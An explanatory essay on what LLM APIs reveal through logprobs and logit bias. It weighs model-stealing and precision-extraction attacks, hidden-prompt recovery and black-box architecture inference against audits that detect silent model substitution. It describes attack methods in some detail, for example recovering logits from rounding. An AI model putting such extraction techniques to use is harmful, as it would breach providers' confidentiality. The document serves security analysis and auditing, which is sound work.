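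Logprobs have become scarce on OpenAI's reasoning models. According to a reply in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, none has offered them since o1-preview, released in September 2024. The developer who started the thread had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers drawn from a set of documents, and had to drop the check when moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the API's error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

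For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove logprobs from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none".

| OpenAI model | Can reasoning be switched off? | Logprobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Never |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Never |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

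OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, and its changelog announcement does not mention logprobs for either. The GPT-6 guide does not list logit bias as an unsupported setting, but it does not confirm that the models accept it. Whether they do matters for security, because the slower attacks need logit bias but not logprobs.

Google has gone back and forth on offering logit bias. PaLM-2 offered it, but in *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a developer moving products from OpenAI to Google's newer Gemini models complained that Gemini lacked it. The developer's company used the setting to ban words and to make the model choose from a short list, such as yes or no.

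Logprobs on Gemini were hard to use at first. A developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily limit after three requests, and another found that several models did not accept such requests at all. Dong (July 2025) announced official support for logprobs on Google's Vertex AI platform in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. Developers then used logprobs with preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1, but users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had worked the day before were failing.

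In a later thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked Google whether the missing logprobs were a fault or a deliberate change. J_Kvt was told that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the earlier thread had reported losing them on 2.5 as well.

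Neither the reply to J_Kvt nor OpenAI's GPT-6 guide gives a reason for withholding logprobs, so there is no good basis for attributing these later restrictions to the 2024 attack. Carlini and colleagues stated in March 2024 that Anthropic offered no logit bias, but their statement does not cover the models the company has released since.

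## Deciding how much an API should reveal

The two groups that found the leak disagreed about how companies should respond. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability and urged companies to understand how small design decisions affect security. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call it a feature, because customers can use it to check which model they are paying for, and they concluded that API practice did not need to change. Regulators also have a stake, because a regulator who assesses a model only once has to assume that the company keeps serving it.

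### The case for revealing less

Competition and safety, the providers' two reasons for secrecy, are weak reasons to hide the width alone. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the width does not give a competitor the full parameters of the output layer or improve the competitor's own model. A competitor could still use the width to guess the model's size, and use that guess to estimate running costs. From their estimate of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo's width, Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters, like most known models of that width. They add that the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

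A better argument for secrecy is that companies can't foresee what an API feature will reveal. Logit bias and logprobs looked harmless until someone combined them, and researchers have since found other leaks in logprobs alone. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2026) shows how to work out the numerical precision of a model's logits from one ordinary API reply, without logit bias. This matters because a provider can save money by running a model at lower precision.

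Their method relies on rounding. Many models compute logits in BF16, a 16-bit format with at most 65,536 different values, but APIs report logprobs in the finer 32-bit format FP32. Every logprob in a reply is a logit minus the same normalising term. If the model uses BF16, an outsider who guesses that term correctly and adds it to each logprob will get 20 logits that are all BF16 values. In an example from the team's blog post, *precision extraction*, three of the logprobs are about −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding about 3.1374 gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, which BF16 can represent exactly. The first logit has at most 65,536 possible values, so there are at most that many candidates for the term, and checking them against the other logprobs eliminates the wrong ones in milliseconds.

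Zhang and colleagues found BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and FP32 logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0. The FP32 results are weaker evidence because the method reports FP32 whenever no coarser format fits, which can also happen if a provider rescales BF16 logits before softmax. The researchers call the leak minor and say that random noise in the logprobs would prevent it. They also write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer expose logprobs on their frontier models because of known vulnerabilities, but they cite no statement from the companies.

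Hidden prompts, the private instructions that companies often place before a customer's text, are more sensitive. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a way to recover them from the model's next-token probabilities over several steps of a reply.

Even a very restrictive API reveals something about its model. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an API that has no logit bias and returns only the logprob of the token the model has just generated. The researchers sent strange prompts, mixing scripts such as Braille, Hebrew and emoji, at a high temperature so that the replies would vary across the vocabulary. After many repetitions, some tokens had appeared at least once for every prompt, so the researchers had a complete table of scores for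 those tokens. They then counted the independent directions in this table, much as the 2024 attack does, and used response times to estimate the model's depth and parameter count.

On 32 open models, the attack's estimates of width were off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four models. Its estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53 per cent for models with more than 3 billion parameters. The attack also needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $200,000 even at $1 per million tokens. Finding the width through logit bias costs a few hundred dollars after OpenAI's fix, so removing logit bias would still give a provider a good deal of protection.

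The argument from unforeseen leaks has no natural limit, because it applies to every number an API returns and even to quick replies. A provider therefore also has to consider what customers would lose without those numbers.

### A model's outputs as its signature

Finlayson and colleagues argue for openness on the grounds that each model's outputs occupy their own subspace. In the toy model from the first section, the logits always satisfy C = A + B. A second model with a different output layer might follow a different rule, such as C = A + 2B. The output (3, 4, 7, −1) fits the first rule but not the second, so anyone who knows both rules can tell which model produced it without knowing the prompt.

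For a real model, the tester collects enough complete outputs from each candidate to define its subspace, then finds the combination of those outputs closest to the new one and measures the remaining gap. Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. They took an output from the 120,000-step snapshot of Pythia-70m, the smallest model they tested. The output fitted that snapshot's subspace but not the subspaces of the snapshots just before and after it, or of similar models.

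A customer who collects outputs over time could, in principle, also work out what kind of change a provider has made.

| What the customer observes | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
| Different logits, same subspace | An edited hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the output layer alone |
| A low-rank change in the subspace | A LoRA update |
| A different subspace | Full fine-tuning |

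LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. Finlayson and colleagues proposed detecting a LoRA update by solving equations that outputs from before and after the update would satisfy, but they left an efficient way of solving them to future work. Their experiment with the Pythia snapshots supports the idea that training moves the subspace, but they did not test the other diagnoses on a commercial API.

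Some of those diagnoses would be hard to make in practice. LoRA updates often leave the output layer alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for change detection in which LoRA alters only the attention layers. The subspace would stay the same, so the update would look like an edited prompt. The paper also reports that GPT-4.1's logprobs fluctuated over two weeks of repeated requests with the same one-letter prompt. A customer would have to separate such noise from a real change before concluding anything from "different logits".

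A dishonest provider could also escape the subspace test by slightly fine-tuning a borrowed model. Later signatures share this weakness. Finlayson and colleagues say in their 2025 work on the ellipsoid that modifying a model's parameters or outputs erases its signature. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes a signature based on the order in which a model ranks tokens, and any change to the weights alters it completely. That sensitivity helps detect updates but doesn't help catch someone who disguises a stolen model. The word "unforgeable" in the title needs qualifying because the paper leaves open whether someone could forge individual outputs.

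### Audits that need less access

Customers can detect unannounced changes to a model without recovering a subspace. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logprobs of the most likely tokens. They average each token's logprob over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly shuffle the replies between the periods and count how often the resulting difference is at least as large.

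They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test using algebra questions and 0.670 for one comparing longer replies. At the GPT-4.1 prices they assumed, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for the test comparing longer replies.

The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When it asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Without confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 were new models and how many were changes in hardware or software.

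Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. The evidence for silent changes is therefore strongest against companies that host other people's open models. These companies have no secret model width to protect, so their case for withholding logprobs is much weaker than OpenAI's or Google's, though they may still have hidden prompts to guard.

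A defender of secrecy can reply that customers of closed models don't need logprobs to detect changes in a model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same answer every time, but on these prompts it sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears.

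This test scored 0.9 on open models at a cost of $2.20 a year, while the next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. The team found suitable prompts for 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, it monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. One host, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

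An extra $2 a year is trivial, so change detection alone no longer justifies exposing logprobs. However, the text-only test failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first word the model wrote. With it, customers can also learn only that something has changed, not what.

Checking that a provider serves the advertised model from the start is a separate problem. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares an API's replies with those of an authentic copy of the model, which the tester must be able to obtain and run on their own computer. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also use different temperatures and hidden prompts, but those settings shift all the replies together, whereas partial substitution makes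 individual replies look wrong for the claimed model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models, and found that substitution was widespread among them. It advises researchers to run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions and be suspicious if accuracy varies by more than 5 per cent.

One useful audit, checking a model's calibration, does depend on logit bias. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80 per cent of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80 per cent. Measuring this normally requires the probabilities, but *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses logit bias when the API hides them.

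Suppose a model must answer "A" for true or "B" for false. If it gives A a probability of exactly 80 per cent, A's logit exceeds B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With a bias of −1.39 added to A, the model therefore still writes A only if the original probability was at least 80 per cent. Plaud and colleagues ask each question once, with a randomly chosen probability threshold, and combine the results over many questions.

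They tried this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, set up to imitate a restricted API. With 1,024 questions, they corrected a model's over- or underconfidence with over 98 per cent of the improvement achieved by someone who saw every probability. Reconstructing the probabilities with Carlini and colleagues' technique took five or six queries per question to do as well.

Calibration is still harder to measure when an API hides probabilities. By the researchers' error bounds, cutting the squared error of a calibration measurement tenfold takes about 316 times as many questions, compared with 32 times when the probabilities are visible. The method for hidden probabilities also handles only questions with two possible answers. It still works when logit bias does not affect the reported logprobs, as has been the case at OpenAI since March 2024, but it would stop working if the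 API removed logit bias altogether.

### Whether distillation is the greater threat

Carlini and colleagues left open whether exact stealing threatens developers more than distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation needs only text, so hiding every score does not prevent it. In 2026 Google reported a distillation campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts. Finding a model's width after OpenAI's fix can take about 62 million queries, but each query returns only one token, while a distillation prompt can return pages.

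OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but both companies' terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

Distillation is a greater commercial threat today than exact stealing. It can copy some of the abilities that customers pay for, while a stolen output layer is useless without the layers beneath it. Khilar's argument that outputs cannot determine many of those deeper weights makes this less likely to change soon. Exact stealing might still matter more to someone planning an attack on the model than to a competitor.

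Distillation also gives providers a better reason to hide logprobs than the 2024 attack does. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that full probabilities help people imitate a model, and that their shortcut makes collecting them cheaper. They reply, correctly, that imitation was already a known threat, but a company losing ground to imitators has little reason to make imitation easier. Research published in August 2026 raises similar questions about the hidden reasoning of newer models.

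### Middle courses

What a provider risks and what its customers gain both depend on the particular setting.

| What the API offers | What outsiders can learn | What customers can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logprobs that respond to logit bias | The width and output layer | Which model produced an output |
| Logit bias without such logprobs | The same, at about 15 times the price | Calibration on two-answer questions |
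| Top logprobs alone | Numerical precision | Silent changes, for $0.14 a year |
| Text alone | Behaviour, through distillation | Silent changes, for $2.20 a year |

OpenAI's arrangement since March 2024 keeps most of these audits possible on the models that still offer both features. A provider could also add a little random noise to the logprobs to hide the numerical precision. Customers could probably still detect changes, since they already average over fluctuating values, but they would need more queries. People who use individual logprobs to judge an answer would get less reliable numbers, and the logprobs would still help anyone who wanted to distil the model.

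Providers could also keep the public API narrow and give vetted auditors fuller access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests for bias by altering a model's internal state along a concept such as gender or race and checking whether the model's decisions change. This often revealed substantial bias where a test that used only inputs and outputs found little. A different input-output test then confirmed the bias, so the first one missed it partly because of how it was designed, and not only because it lacked access to the model's internal state.

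Providers could object that an auditor with access to the internal state might leak far more than the last layer. Running the audit on the provider's own computers would reduce that risk, but outsiders would then have to trust equipment they do not control. Customers could object to relying on an auditor they did not choose. They could also object that an audit covers only the version the auditor saw, so a provider could change the model after passing.

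Cheap public monitoring would help with that last problem. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using it as an alarm that triggers a more thorough investigation. It would work only if providers left the ordinary API open enough for the tests and treated monitoring queries like any others. In September 2025, the researchers noticed that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, while their test uses only one. OpenAI's own API still allowed one-token outputs, and the researchers do not say why the limit appeared. Still, a regulator who relied on such monitoring would need some say over changes like that.
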